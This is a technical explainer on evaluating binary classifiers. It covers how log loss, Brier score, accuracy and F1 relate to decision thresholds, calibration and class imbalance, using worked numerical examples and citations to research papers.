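Suppose protecting a crop from frost costs a grower 10, and frost on an unprotected crop costs 100. The cost ratio $c$ is 10/100, or 0.1. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm wastes 10, and a missed frost costs an extra 90 because protection would have cost 10 anyway. If we divide both by 100, a false positive costs $c$ and a false negative costs $1-c$.

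If the probability of frost is $p$, protecting the crop has an expected cost of $c(1-p)$, and leaving it unprotected has an expected cost of $(1-c)p$. Protection is cheaper when $p$ is above $c$, so the right decision threshold is the cost ratio $c$, provided the probabilities are correct.

Regret is the average cost of a model's decisions above the cost of perfect decisions. With the threshold set to $c$, it is:

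$$R(c) = \frac{c \times FP(c) + (1-c) \times FN(c)}{N}$$

Here $FP(c)$ and $FN(c)$ are the numbers of false positives and false negatives at that threshold. Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss can all be written in terms of regret:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2R(\tfrac{1}{2})$$

$$\text{Brier score} = 2\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc$$

$$\text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 measures performance on a single decision problem, in which false positives and false negatives are equally bad. The Brier score covers every threshold from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. Log loss also covers every threshold, but gives more weight to those near 0 and 1, where one type of error is much worse than the other. Its weights add up to infinity, so it is a weighted sum of regrets rather than an average.

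A single case is enough to check the last two formulas. Take a true accept to which the model gives probability $q$. The model wrongly labels it reject whenever the threshold $c$ is above $q$, and the mistake costs $1-c$. Adding up these costs gives:

$$2\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = (1-q)^2 \qquad\qquad \int_q^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \int_q^1\frac{dc}{c} = -\ln q$$

These are the squared error and the log loss of the case. The same holds for true rejects. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2 when they state the Brier result as a theorem, but they include it in their appendix proof. Omitting it doesn't affect how the score ranks models.

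Flores and colleagues credit the integral to Shuford and co-workers (1966) and its interpretation as a set of decision problems to Schervish (1989). In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) emphasize that every proper score is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, and that scores differ only in the weights. For example, the loss behind boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, leads to a proper score with the weight $(c(1-c))^{-3/2}$, which is even more concentrated at the extremes than log loss's weight.

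All this assumes that people take the probabilities at face value and set their threshold to the cost ratio. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) shows how much depends on this assumption by comparing a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree on the same data. The table gives the expected loss when all cost ratios are equally likely, on a scale that includes the factor of 2.

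| How people set the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases labelled positive equals the cost ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The first row contains the error rates, because either kind of error does the same harm on average to a person who never moves the threshold. Accuracy therefore also measures how well someone does who faces many cost ratios and ignores them. The second row contains the two Brier scores. The decision tree is better in both rows.

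In the third row, people use only the order of the scores and ignore their values. Naive Bayes does better there because it ranked the cases well, even though its probabilities were misleading. Brier score and log loss measure how well a classifier serves people who believe its probabilities, as most people do unless warned not to.

### Why extreme thresholds matter when accepts are rare

Adding up the weights over a range of thresholds shows how much each range can contribute to the two scores.

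| Thresholds | Weight in the Brier score | Weight in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.80 | 2.20 |

Log loss gives slightly more weight to thresholds between 1% and 10% than to those between 10% and 50%. It spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold $c$, $\ln(c/(1-c))$, and the lower range is slightly wider on that scale. The Brier score gives the lower range less than a quarter as much weight as the higher one.

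When positives are rare, most correct probabilities are low, and so are many useful thresholds. For example, Flores and colleagues note that the recommended thresholds for offering women tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer include estimated risks of 1.66% and 3%. At a threshold of 50%, hardly any women would qualify, so a good model and a poor one would lead to almost the same decisions.

Suppose a group of cases has a true probability of 1%, and one model predicts 1% while another predicts 0.1%. Their labels differ only at thresholds between those two values. If a missed accept is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost ratio is 0.5%, which is such a threshold. The first model then labels the group accept, with a regret of 0.00495. Because the second model understates the probability, it labels the group reject, which roughly doubles the regret to 0.00995.

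| | Reports 1% | Reports 0.1% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at threshold 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | none |
| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.8% |
| Log loss | 0.0560 | 0.0701 | 25% |

The Brier score does detect the difference, as a strictly proper score must, but sampling error could easily hide a change of 0.8%. Log loss is more sensitive to it because so much of its weight is on low thresholds. For two probabilities that are close together, the excess log loss is approximately:

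$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

An error of one percentage point therefore raises the expected log loss about 25 times as much when the true probability is 1% as when it is 50%, as long as the approximation holds. The same error raises the expected Brier score equally in both cases.

This emphasis suits decisions about rare and costly events but is a drawback when nobody faces such extreme cost ratios. Buja and colleagues mention heavy reliance on extreme probabilities as a known problem in logistic regression.

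### Are accuracy and F1 proper?

Van Calster and colleagues add two categories below strictly proper. A measure is semi-proper if other forecasts can score as well as the true probabilities but never better, and improper if some wrong forecast can score better.

Accuracy is semi-proper at a threshold of 0.5, so Buja and colleagues list the error rate as a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. At any other threshold it is improper. For example, if the true probability is again 0.3 but the threshold is 0.1, an honest report of 0.3 leads to the label "accept", which is right 30% of the time, while a false report of 0.05 leads to "reject", which is right 70% of the time.

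Using a threshold of 0.1 with accuracy is inconsistent, because that threshold makes sense only if a missed accept is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and accuracy counts them equally. Weighting false alarms by the threshold $c$ and missed accepts by $1-c$ removes the inconsistency and turns accuracy into regret, which is semi-proper at every threshold.

The simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, which uses a threshold of 0.1, shows how large the effect can be. Two of the distorted versions divide low probabilities by ten and move high ones nine-tenths of the way to 1. "High" means at or above the prevalence of 0.304 in one version and at or above 0.5 in the other. The regret figures below follow from the net benefit the paper reports.

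| | True probabilities | Distorted around 0.304 | Distorted around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.408 | 0.678 | 0.737 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.624 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.190 | 0.333 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Log loss | 0.530 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Regret at $c$ = 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.187 |

The version distorted around 0.304 scores higher than the true probabilities on accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation. At a threshold of 0.1, the true probabilities catch about 97% of the positive cases, with many false alarms, while the distorted version catches about 68%. That threshold implies that missing a positive case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the distorted version's decisions are much worse, and its log loss and regret are both higher.

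In real patients, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX also gave probabilities that were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by fitting a logistic regression to the model's output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss per patient | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.691 |
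| F1 at threshold 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |

The correction was fitted on the same 894 patients used to evaluate it, so log loss was bound to improve. Accuracy and F1 fell because raising the probabilities moved more patients above the 10% threshold. The recalls in the paper imply that the model then caught 13 more malignant tumours and recommended 105 more unnecessary advanced operations, a net increase of 92 mistakes. But the threshold implies that a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations. By that weighting, catching 13 more cancers outweighs up to 117 unnecessary operations, so the corrected model was slightly better for its purpose.

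F1 is harder to classify because it is a ratio of totals rather than an average over cases. Van Calster and colleagues call it improper at most thresholds but semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. They base that exception on their one simulation, and the exception doesn't hold in general.

F1 at a fixed threshold can be higher for a model that reports wrong probabilities. Suppose 100 cases have a true probability of 0.8 of being positive, another 100 have 0.2, and the remaining 800 have 0, so the prevalence is 10%. With a threshold of 0.1, a model that reports the true probabilities labels the first two groups positive. It gets 100 true positives and 100 false positives, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that wrongly reports 0.05 for the second group labels only the first group positive. It gets 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.80.

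Van Calster and colleagues also require a measure to have a clear focus, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for how serious each kind of error is. They fault F1 because it ignores true negatives, which amounts to a judgement about what matters, without stating how serious each kind of error is. Of the 32 measures they assess, 17 meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same count.

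The second criterion leaves more room for judgement than the first. Van Calster and colleagues, who are writing about medicine, accept that true negatives may hardly matter in some other fields. A search engine, for instance, gets little credit for the millions of irrelevant pages it doesn't show. F1 has a clearer purpose there, but a wrong set of probabilities can still get a higher F1 than the right one.

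## How can log loss and accuracy rank two models in opposite orders?

The less accurate of two models can have the better log loss for two reasons. The more accurate model may be far too confident when it is wrong. Or the less accurate model's probabilities may contain useful information that doesn't affect its predicted labels, because the probabilities involved all lie on the same side of the threshold. Recalibrating the probabilities corrects overconfidence, but it can't remove a disagreement between the two metrics that comes from the threshold.

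### Overconfident mistakes

Suppose model A's labels are right 95% of the time, and it always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. Model B's labels are right 93% of the time, and it always gives them 93%. Both models are as reliable when they answer accept as when they answer reject. Their log losses are:

$$\text{A: } -0.95\ln 0.999 - 0.05\ln 0.001 = 0.0010 + 0.3454 = 0.346$$

$$\text{B: } -0.93\ln 0.93 - 0.07\ln 0.07 = 0.0675 + 0.1861 = 0.254$$

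A makes fewer mistakes than B, but its log loss on each one is 6.91 nats, compared with 2.66 for each of B's. Almost all of A's log loss comes from the 5% of cases it gets wrong.

Suppose someone checks A on other data, finds that only 95% of its labels are right, and lowers its confidence in each label from 99.9% to 95%. A's labels don't change, so its accuracy stays the same. B needs no correction because its probabilities already match how often its labels are right.

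| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Log loss | 0.346 | 0.254 |
| Log loss after recalibration | 0.199 | 0.254 |
| Brier score | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.048 | 0.065 |

After recalibration, A also has the lower log loss. It already had the better Brier score, because a squared error can't exceed 1 however confident the mistake. Mild overconfidence would not have reversed the order on log loss, since A would have scored better than B at any confidence from 85% to 99%. A scored worse only because its confidence was above 99%.

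### Calibration loss and refinement loss

Recalibration reduced A's log loss by 0.148, to 0.199. The 0.148 is the calibration loss, and the remaining 0.199 is the refinement loss. Any model's log loss can be split this way, which follows from the previous section's formula for the extra log loss from reporting a wrong probability.

Group the cases by the probability the model gave them. Let $w_q$ be the share of cases with prediction $q$, and let $c_q$ be the share of accepts among those cases. Within the group, the average log loss is $-c_q\ln q-(1-c_q)\ln(1-q)$. This is the expected loss of reporting $q$ when the true probability is $c_q$, so it equals the entropy of $c_q$ plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $c_q$ and $q$. Averaging over the groups gives:

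$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{\sum_q w_q\left[c_q\ln\frac{c_q}{q} + (1-c_q)\ln\frac{1-c_q}{1-q}\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_q w_q\bigl[-c_q\ln c_q - (1-c_q)\ln(1-c_q)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

The prediction $q$ appears only in the calibration loss, which is zero when every prediction matches the observed share of accepts in its group. The refinement loss depends on how the model groups the cases, not on the probabilities it assigns to the groups. It is zero when every group contains only accepts or only rejects. It is largest when every group has the same share of accepts. It then equals the log loss of the base-rate forecast, which predicts the prevalence for every case.

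Meteorologists had this decomposition for the Brier score in the 1960s, and Jochen Bröcker extended it to all proper scores in 2009. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) restate it in a form that is easier to use. They prove that the refinement loss is the lowest loss that any function of the model's predictions can achieve. The calibration loss is therefore the most that the loss could fall by remapping the model's probabilities without looking at the cases again.

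This suggests estimating both parts by fitting a recalibration function and measuring the loss before and after applying it. The function can't be too flexible, because most models give nearly every case its own probability, so nearly every group contains a single case and has a $c_q$ of 0 or 1. A fully flexible function would fit those outcomes exactly, making the estimated refinement loss close to zero. A function that is too simple would miss some of the miscalibration, which would then be counted as refinement loss.

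### Temperature scaling

The simplest recalibration function in common use has one parameter, the temperature $T$, which divides the log-odds of every prediction:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer picks the value that gives the lowest log loss on data held out from training. For model A, the log-odds of 0.999 are 6.91 and the log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94, so the right temperature is 6.91/2.94, or about 2.35.

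A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which stay zero when divided by $T$. Predictions above 0.5 therefore stay above it and predictions below it stay below, so the labels at a threshold of 0.5 don't change, and neither do accuracy, F1 or either recall. Scaling also keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC is the same. Labels at other thresholds can change. For example, scaling raises A's lowest prediction from 0.1% to 5%, which turns a reject into an accept at a threshold of 1%.

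In a typical example from *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It classified 86.8% of them correctly. Temperature scaling cut its log loss from 0.503 to 0.363 without changing its accuracy. A less accurate model with a log loss of 0.40 would have ranked above DistilBERT on log loss before the scaling and below it afterwards.

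A single temperature can't raise or lower all the probabilities together, which is often what a model of a rare class needs. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all calibration loss when classes are balanced, but note that imbalanced data call for an added intercept. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, which is the intercept. In Lavi and colleagues' tests on six tabular datasets, four of them medical, the uncorrected models had an average log loss of 0.376. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.346 and Platt scaling to 0.300, while average AUROC stayed at 0.821. Temperature scaling thus left more than half of the removable loss in place, so judging the models by their log loss after temperature scaling would have understated how well they separated the classes.

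### How training produces overconfidence

The best-known report of log loss and accuracy diverging is a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues, who also introduced temperature scaling for neural networks. They found that the networks of their day were more overconfident than older ones, and that log loss on new data started to get worse earlier in training than accuracy did.

The decomposition explains how this happens. After many passes over the same training cases, a network labels nearly all of them correctly and can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new cases, so the extra confidence raises its calibration loss, even while its refinement loss falls because it is still learning to separate the classes.

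The 2017 finding does not apply to all neural networks today. According to Berta and colleagues, large models that see their training data only once are often well calibrated, because they have less opportunity to overfit. Fine-tuning such a model for a specific task usually involves several passes over a small dataset, which tends to make it overconfident.

This matters for early stopping, which means saving a model at several points in training and keeping the version with the lowest log loss on validation data. Berta and colleagues observed that calibration loss and refinement loss reach their minimums at different times, so the version with the lowest log loss, which is their sum, comes too early to minimize one and too late to minimize the other. They propose using log loss after temperature scaling to estimate refinement loss, keeping the version with the lowest estimate, and correcting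 its calibration at the end.

They tested the rule on two image networks and three image datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. It gave lower test log loss than stopping on ordinary validation loss and then applying temperature scaling, and it was more consistent than stopping on accuracy. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, while stopping on accuracy often led to a poor log loss even after recalibration. Results on smaller datasets were noisier. Accuracy seems to be a crude guide to refinement because it evaluates the predictions at only one threshold.

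### Information below the threshold

Log loss and accuracy can also rank perfectly calibrated models in opposite orders. Suppose 290 of 2,900 cases are accepts, a prevalence of 10%. Model C gives 900 cases a 30% probability of being accepts, and 270 of them are. It gives the other 2,000 a 1% probability, and 20 of them are accepts.

Neither probability reaches 0.5, so C labels every case reject. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a model that has learned nothing, and its accept recall is zero. Yet anyone who followed up only the 900 cases in the 30% group would find 93% of the accepts with less than a third of the work. Log loss registers this:

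$$\tfrac{900}{2900}\times 0.611 + \tfrac{2000}{2900}\times 0.056 = 0.228$$

The base-rate forecast scores 0.325. All of the difference is refinement, as neither forecast has any calibration loss.

The models so far have tied on accuracy, but adding model D produces a reversal. Model D gives 50 cases a probability of 80%, and 40 of them are accepts. It gives the remaining 2,850 cases the same probability, 8.8%, which is the share of accepts among them.

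| | Base-rate forecast | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Accepts found at threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.301 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

D is more accurate but has a much worse log loss. Recalibration can't change either result, because both models are already calibrated. Which model is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Computing the regret from the previous section at every threshold shows that C leads to better decisions between 1% and about 27%, and D between about 27% and 80%. Outside those ranges they lead to the same decisions. Accuracy measures decisions only at the 50% threshold, where D does better.

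Something similar seems to have happened with a stroke-risk model in Lavi and colleagues' experiments. Recalibrating it with an intercept reduced its error rate from 6.75% to 4.89%. In the public version of that dataset, about 4.9% of patients had a stroke, so the recalibrated model was about as accurate as one that never predicts a stroke. Few patients have a stroke risk above 50%, so a calibrated model will seldom give a risk that high, and matching the accuracy of a model that never predicts a stroke is not a sign of failure.

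### F1 has a threshold of its own

F1 can disagree with both accuracy and log loss, because the threshold that suits it is neither 0.5 nor a cost ratio. For the accept class, F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of cases labelled accept plus the number of true accepts. Labelling one more case accept, if its probability is $p$, adds $2p$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. That raises the ratio if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. The best rule is therefore to label a case accept if:

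$$p \ge \frac{\text{best achievable F1}}{2}$$

F1 is at most 1, so its best threshold is never above 0.5, and for a rare class it is usually far below.

Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues (2013) appear to have published the earliest proof, in *Beyond Fano's Inequality*. They show that taking any labelling of the cases and relabelling them with half of its F1 as the threshold never lowers F1. They then prove that exactly one threshold equals half of the F1 it produces, and that this is the threshold that maximizes F1. Their proof assumes true probabilities and an unlimited number of test cases. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting a derivative to zero, and credits it to Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge the earlier proof and generalize it to scores that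 are not probabilities.

Models C and D show the effect. At a threshold of 0.5, accept F1 is 0 for C and 0.24 for D. C reaches its best F1, 0.45, at any threshold between 0.01 and 0.30, a range that includes half that F1 (0.225). D can't improve on 0.24. D therefore has the higher F1 at the default threshold, but C has the higher F1 when each model uses its best threshold.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that if two systems make the same number of errors, and so have the same accuracy, the one that labels more cases positive has the higher F1. With 100 positive cases, a model with 20 false positives and 40 false negatives has an F1 of 0.67, and one with 40 false positives and 20 false negatives has an F1 of 0.73. Ferrer calls it odd to reward this, and recommends stating the cost of each error instead.

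The best threshold for F1 also depends on the other cases in the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a 10% probability of being positive gets a positive label if that is the highest probability in its batch. It gets a negative label if the other cases in a large batch each have a probability of 50%, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3.

When a model has no information about a class, labeling every case positive gives it the best F1. Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they tagged biomedical articles using 26,853 possible subject headings. They set the thresholds to maximize macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over headings. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.02%, so the system gave that heading to 980 articles, more than a third of the test set, and macro-F1 did not reveal the problem.

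### How often do the rankings disagree?

*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) found only a few studies that measured how well different scores agree on the order of models. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, the source of the credit and marketing results above, reports recurring conflicts between measures across ten classification datasets. However, much of its evidence is that one measure is high while another is low, which can happen even when both measures rank the models in the same order.

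*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for models of biomedical tables, contains the largest recent comparison. It ranked the same models by several measures on 48 binary datasets and compared each ranking with the AUROC ranking. The last column below is calculated from Kendall's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

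| Compared with AUROC | Median Spearman correlation | Median Kendall correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.926 | 0.800 | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.674 | 0.520 | 24% |
| Log loss | 0.608 | 0.452 | 27% |

On a typical dataset, log loss and AUROC ranked more than a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. They ranked different models first on 28 of the 48 datasets. Agreement was weaker where the classes were imbalanced, with the correlation for log loss falling from 0.705 to 0.489. Some of these reversals may be between nearly tied models, and the correlations alone don't show how many would disappear after recalibration. These results also compare log loss with AUROC rather than with accuracy.

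Lavi and colleagues included both accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over bins of predictions. The signs below are negative because lower log loss and ECE are better.

| Spearman correlation | With accuracy | With AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| ECE | −0.83 | −0.22 |

They conclude that ECE mostly duplicates accuracy, while log loss also reflects how well a model separates the classes. The data can't support such a general claim, because the correlations were computed across 21 ways of recalibrating the same models, not across 21 separately trained ones. Many of these methods preserve the order of the cases, so AUROC barely varied among them, and a method that made the probabilities worse was likely to worsen both ECE and accuracy. Rankings of independent models could be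 quite different.

The choice of threshold can cause larger disagreements than any of these. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) compared 11 systems that judge whether a generated text is faithful to its source. Opitz fitted each system's threshold on eight datasets and measured its accuracy on a ninth, as a user with no labelled data would have to do. The system that ranked third by average AUROC ranked first by average accuracy.

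On one dataset, a system called FactCC had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 18%, presumably because nearly all its scores fell on the wrong side of the borrowed threshold. On another, the word-matching score BLEU had the lowest AUROC, 0.49, but the second-highest accuracy, 89.8%. Three other systems had the same accuracy there, which suggests that all four gave every text the same label. The system with the best AUROC on that dataset ranked tenth of 11 by accuracy.

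*FILM* reports a similar conflict for training methods designed for imbalanced data. In one of its comparisons, AUROC and F1 almost never ranked two methods in the same order.

### Choosing between models that disagree

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) treats a high AUROC with a poor log loss as a sign of bad calibration. That is usually right, but a high accuracy with a poor log loss can occur with bad calibration, as in model A, or without it, as in model D. Recalibrating both candidates and comparing them again shows whether calibration is the cause.

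In the procedure Ferrer describes, the developer scores the original probabilities, fits a recalibration function, and scores the new probabilities with the same measure. The calibration loss is the drop in the score. If it is large, the developer can easily improve the model by keeping the recalibration function as a final step. Only a better classifier will help if the score is poor but the calibration loss is small. In Ferrer's experience, a recalibration function with a scale and an intercept is nearly always enough.

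The recalibration function needs data separate from both the training set and the test set. If it is fitted on the test cases, it partly overfits them, which makes the calibration loss look larger than it is. Complicated functions can also make a model worse. One method that Lavi and colleagues applied to an image model with 1,000 classes raised its log loss from 1.5 to 15.9 and cut its accuracy from 79% to 0.3%.

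Low calibration loss alone is not a reason to choose a model, because the base-rate forecast has none and yet gives every case the same probability. The relevant figure is the log loss of the probabilities that users will receive, whether recalibrated or original. If they will receive the original ones, model B is the better choice in the first example.

Chance can also reverse a ranking. If models A and B made their mistakes independently on a test set of 1,000 cases, the gaps in accuracy and log loss would each be less than two standard errors, so a developer couldn't be confident of either ranking.

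If log loss and accuracy still rank the models differently after recalibration, and the test set is large, the models do well at different thresholds, as C and D do. The choice then depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed accept. C suits someone who would follow up ten cases to find one accept, while D suits someone who acts only on cases that are more likely than not to be accepts.

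## Does class imbalance distort log loss as well?

Yes, though it mainly distorts comparisons between test sets, not between models on one test set. The base-rate forecast, which gives every case the prevalence π, has a log loss equal to the entropy of the prevalence:

$$H(\pi) = -\pi\ln\pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

It shrinks as accepts become rarer, although the forecast uses no information about individual cases.

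| Prevalence | Log loss of the base-rate forecast | A log loss of 0.05 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 632% |

A log loss of 0.05 is excellent on a balanced test set. At 1% prevalence, it is barely better than the loss from predicting the prevalence for every example, and at 0.1% prevalence, it is six times the loss from that same method.

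Class imbalance distorts accuracy more than log loss, because a classifier that always answers "reject" can have higher accuracy than a useful model on the same test set. On log loss, a calibrated model that separates the classes even slightly should, on average, beat the base-rate forecast.

### Normalised entropy and the skill score

The usual repair is to divide a model's log loss by that of the base-rate forecast:

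$$\text{normalised entropy} = \frac{\text{log loss}}{H(\pi)} \qquad\qquad \text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{log loss}}{H(\pi)}$$

A perfect model has a normalised entropy of 0 and a skill score of 1, while the base-rate forecast has a normalised entropy of 1 and a skill score of 0. Ferrer points out that a normalised value above 1 means the model is worse than a system that ignores its input.

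Xinran He and colleagues introduced normalised entropy in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). Click rates differ between countries and change during the day, so an advertising model's raw log loss can change even when the model doesn't. Hou, Liu and colleagues still use normalised entropy as their main measure in *Kunlun* (2026), which describes a model that Meta, formerly Facebook, uses for advertisements. They prefer it to AUROC because it also reflects calibration.

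The skill score matches an analogue of R-squared that McFadden proposed in 1974, which SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* gives as $1 - \ln L/\ln L_0$. Here $L$ is the likelihood of the fitted model and $L_0$ that of a model with only an intercept. Each log-likelihood is minus the number of cases times the log loss, so the number of cases cancels and the formula equals the skill score. McFadden's version uses the data that the model was fitted to, which keeps it between 0 and 1, but the score can be negative on a test set.

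Names and baselines vary between papers. *Field-aware Factorization Machines in a Real-world Online Advertising System* (2017) calls the skill score "normalized log loss", so a higher value is better there. *An Ensemble-based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (2017) divides by the entropy of the click rate in the training data, which can make a model look better than it is if the rate has since fallen. For example, if the click rate is 2% in training and 1% in the test set, a model that predicts 2% for every case has a log loss of 0.059. Dividing by the training entropy of 0.098 gives 0.60, so the model appears to have learned a lot. Dividing by the test entropy gives 1.06.

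In the following example, which uses invented numbers, raw log loss and skill rank two models in opposite orders. The first model is tested on 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It gives 200 of them a 10% probability of fraud, and 20 of those are fraudulent. It gives the other 9,800 a probability of 0.82%, which matches the 80 frauds among them. The second model is tested on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. It gives 5,000 of them an 80% probability of spam and the rest 20%, and these probabilities match the share of spam in each group.

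| | Fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.053 | 0.500 |
| Log loss of the base-rate forecast | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Skill score | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The fraud model's log loss is about a tenth of the spam model's, even though it has learned much less about its cases. A model can also be better than its log loss suggests, as with the real ovarian tumour model ADNEX. Its uncorrected log loss was 0.414, which would be worse than the base-rate forecast at 10% prevalence. But 434 of the 894 patients had malignant tumours, so its skill score was 0.40.

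Dividing by the entropy fixes the zero point of the scale but doesn't remove all dependence on prevalence. Take the earlier model with an accept recall of 80% and a reject recall of 90%. Suppose it gives one probability to every case it labels accept and another to every case it labels reject, and that both probabilities are calibrated at each prevalence.

| | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
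| Probability given to cases labelled accept | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.075 |
| Probability given to cases labelled reject | 0.18 | 0.024 | 0.0022 |
| Log loss | 0.418 | 0.212 | 0.043 |
| Skill score | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The model separates the classes equally well in all three columns, with an AUROC of 0.85, but its skill score falls by two-fifths. A modest skill score is therefore weaker evidence of a poor model on a rare class than on balanced data.

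Pooling data from sources with different accept rates can inflate the skill score. If half of a test set comes from a source with 1% accepts and half from a source with 50%, a model that simply predicts each source's accept rate has a skill score of 0.34. Computed separately for each source, its score is 0.

### What each class contributes

Log loss splits by class in the same way as accuracy. If $L_A$ is the average loss over the true accepts and $L_R$ the average over the true rejects:

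$$\text{log loss} = \pi L_A + (1-\pi)L_R$$

The rare class also has a small weight in log loss, but its loss per case can be large. If 1% of cases are accepts, forecasting that base rate for every case gives a loss of 4.61 nats on each accept and 0.01 on each reject, so the accepts contribute 82% of the total loss.

The next test set, also invented, has 10,000 cases and 20 accepts. Models E and F flag the same 34 cases, 14 of which are accepts, and miss the other 6 accepts. E is more confident than F in both groups.

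| Cases | Number | Probability from E | Probability from F | E's summed loss | F's summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged accepts | 14 | 50% | 25% | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Missed accepts | 6 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 45.6 | 37.3 |
| Flagged rejects | 20 | 50% | 25% | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Other rejects | 9,960 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5.0 | 19.9 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | | **74.2** | **82.4** |

Dividing by 10,000 gives a log loss of 0.0074 for E and 0.0082 for F. The base-rate forecast scores 0.0144, so the skill scores are 0.49 and 0.43. Six missed accepts account for more than 60% of E's log loss, while the 9,960 rejects it handled well account for 7%.

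A single prediction can reverse this ranking. If E had given one of the six missed accepts a probability of one in 10 million instead of 0.05%, its log loss would rise to 0.0083, slightly worse than F's. Ferrer considers this heavy penalty desirable in many applications, and argues that a system which sometimes gives a patient with a tumour a probability of zero should probably not be used. The penalty is a good reason to investigate the prediction, but a weaker reason to prefer F, since E has the lower log loss on the other 9,999 cases.

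### How uncertain is a comparison with 20 accepts?

E and F were tested on the same cases, so the natural quantity to study is the difference between their losses on each case, $d_i$. If $\bar d$ is the average difference and $N$ the number of cases, its standard error is:

$$SE(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt N}, \qquad s_d^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula for comparing language models, with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

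E's log loss minus F's is −0.69 on each flagged accept, +1.39 on each missed accept, +0.41 on each flagged reject and −0.0015 on each of the other rejects. The average difference is −0.00082, with a standard error of 0.00046. E's log loss is 10% lower than F's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0017 to +0.0001, so the test doesn't establish that E is better.

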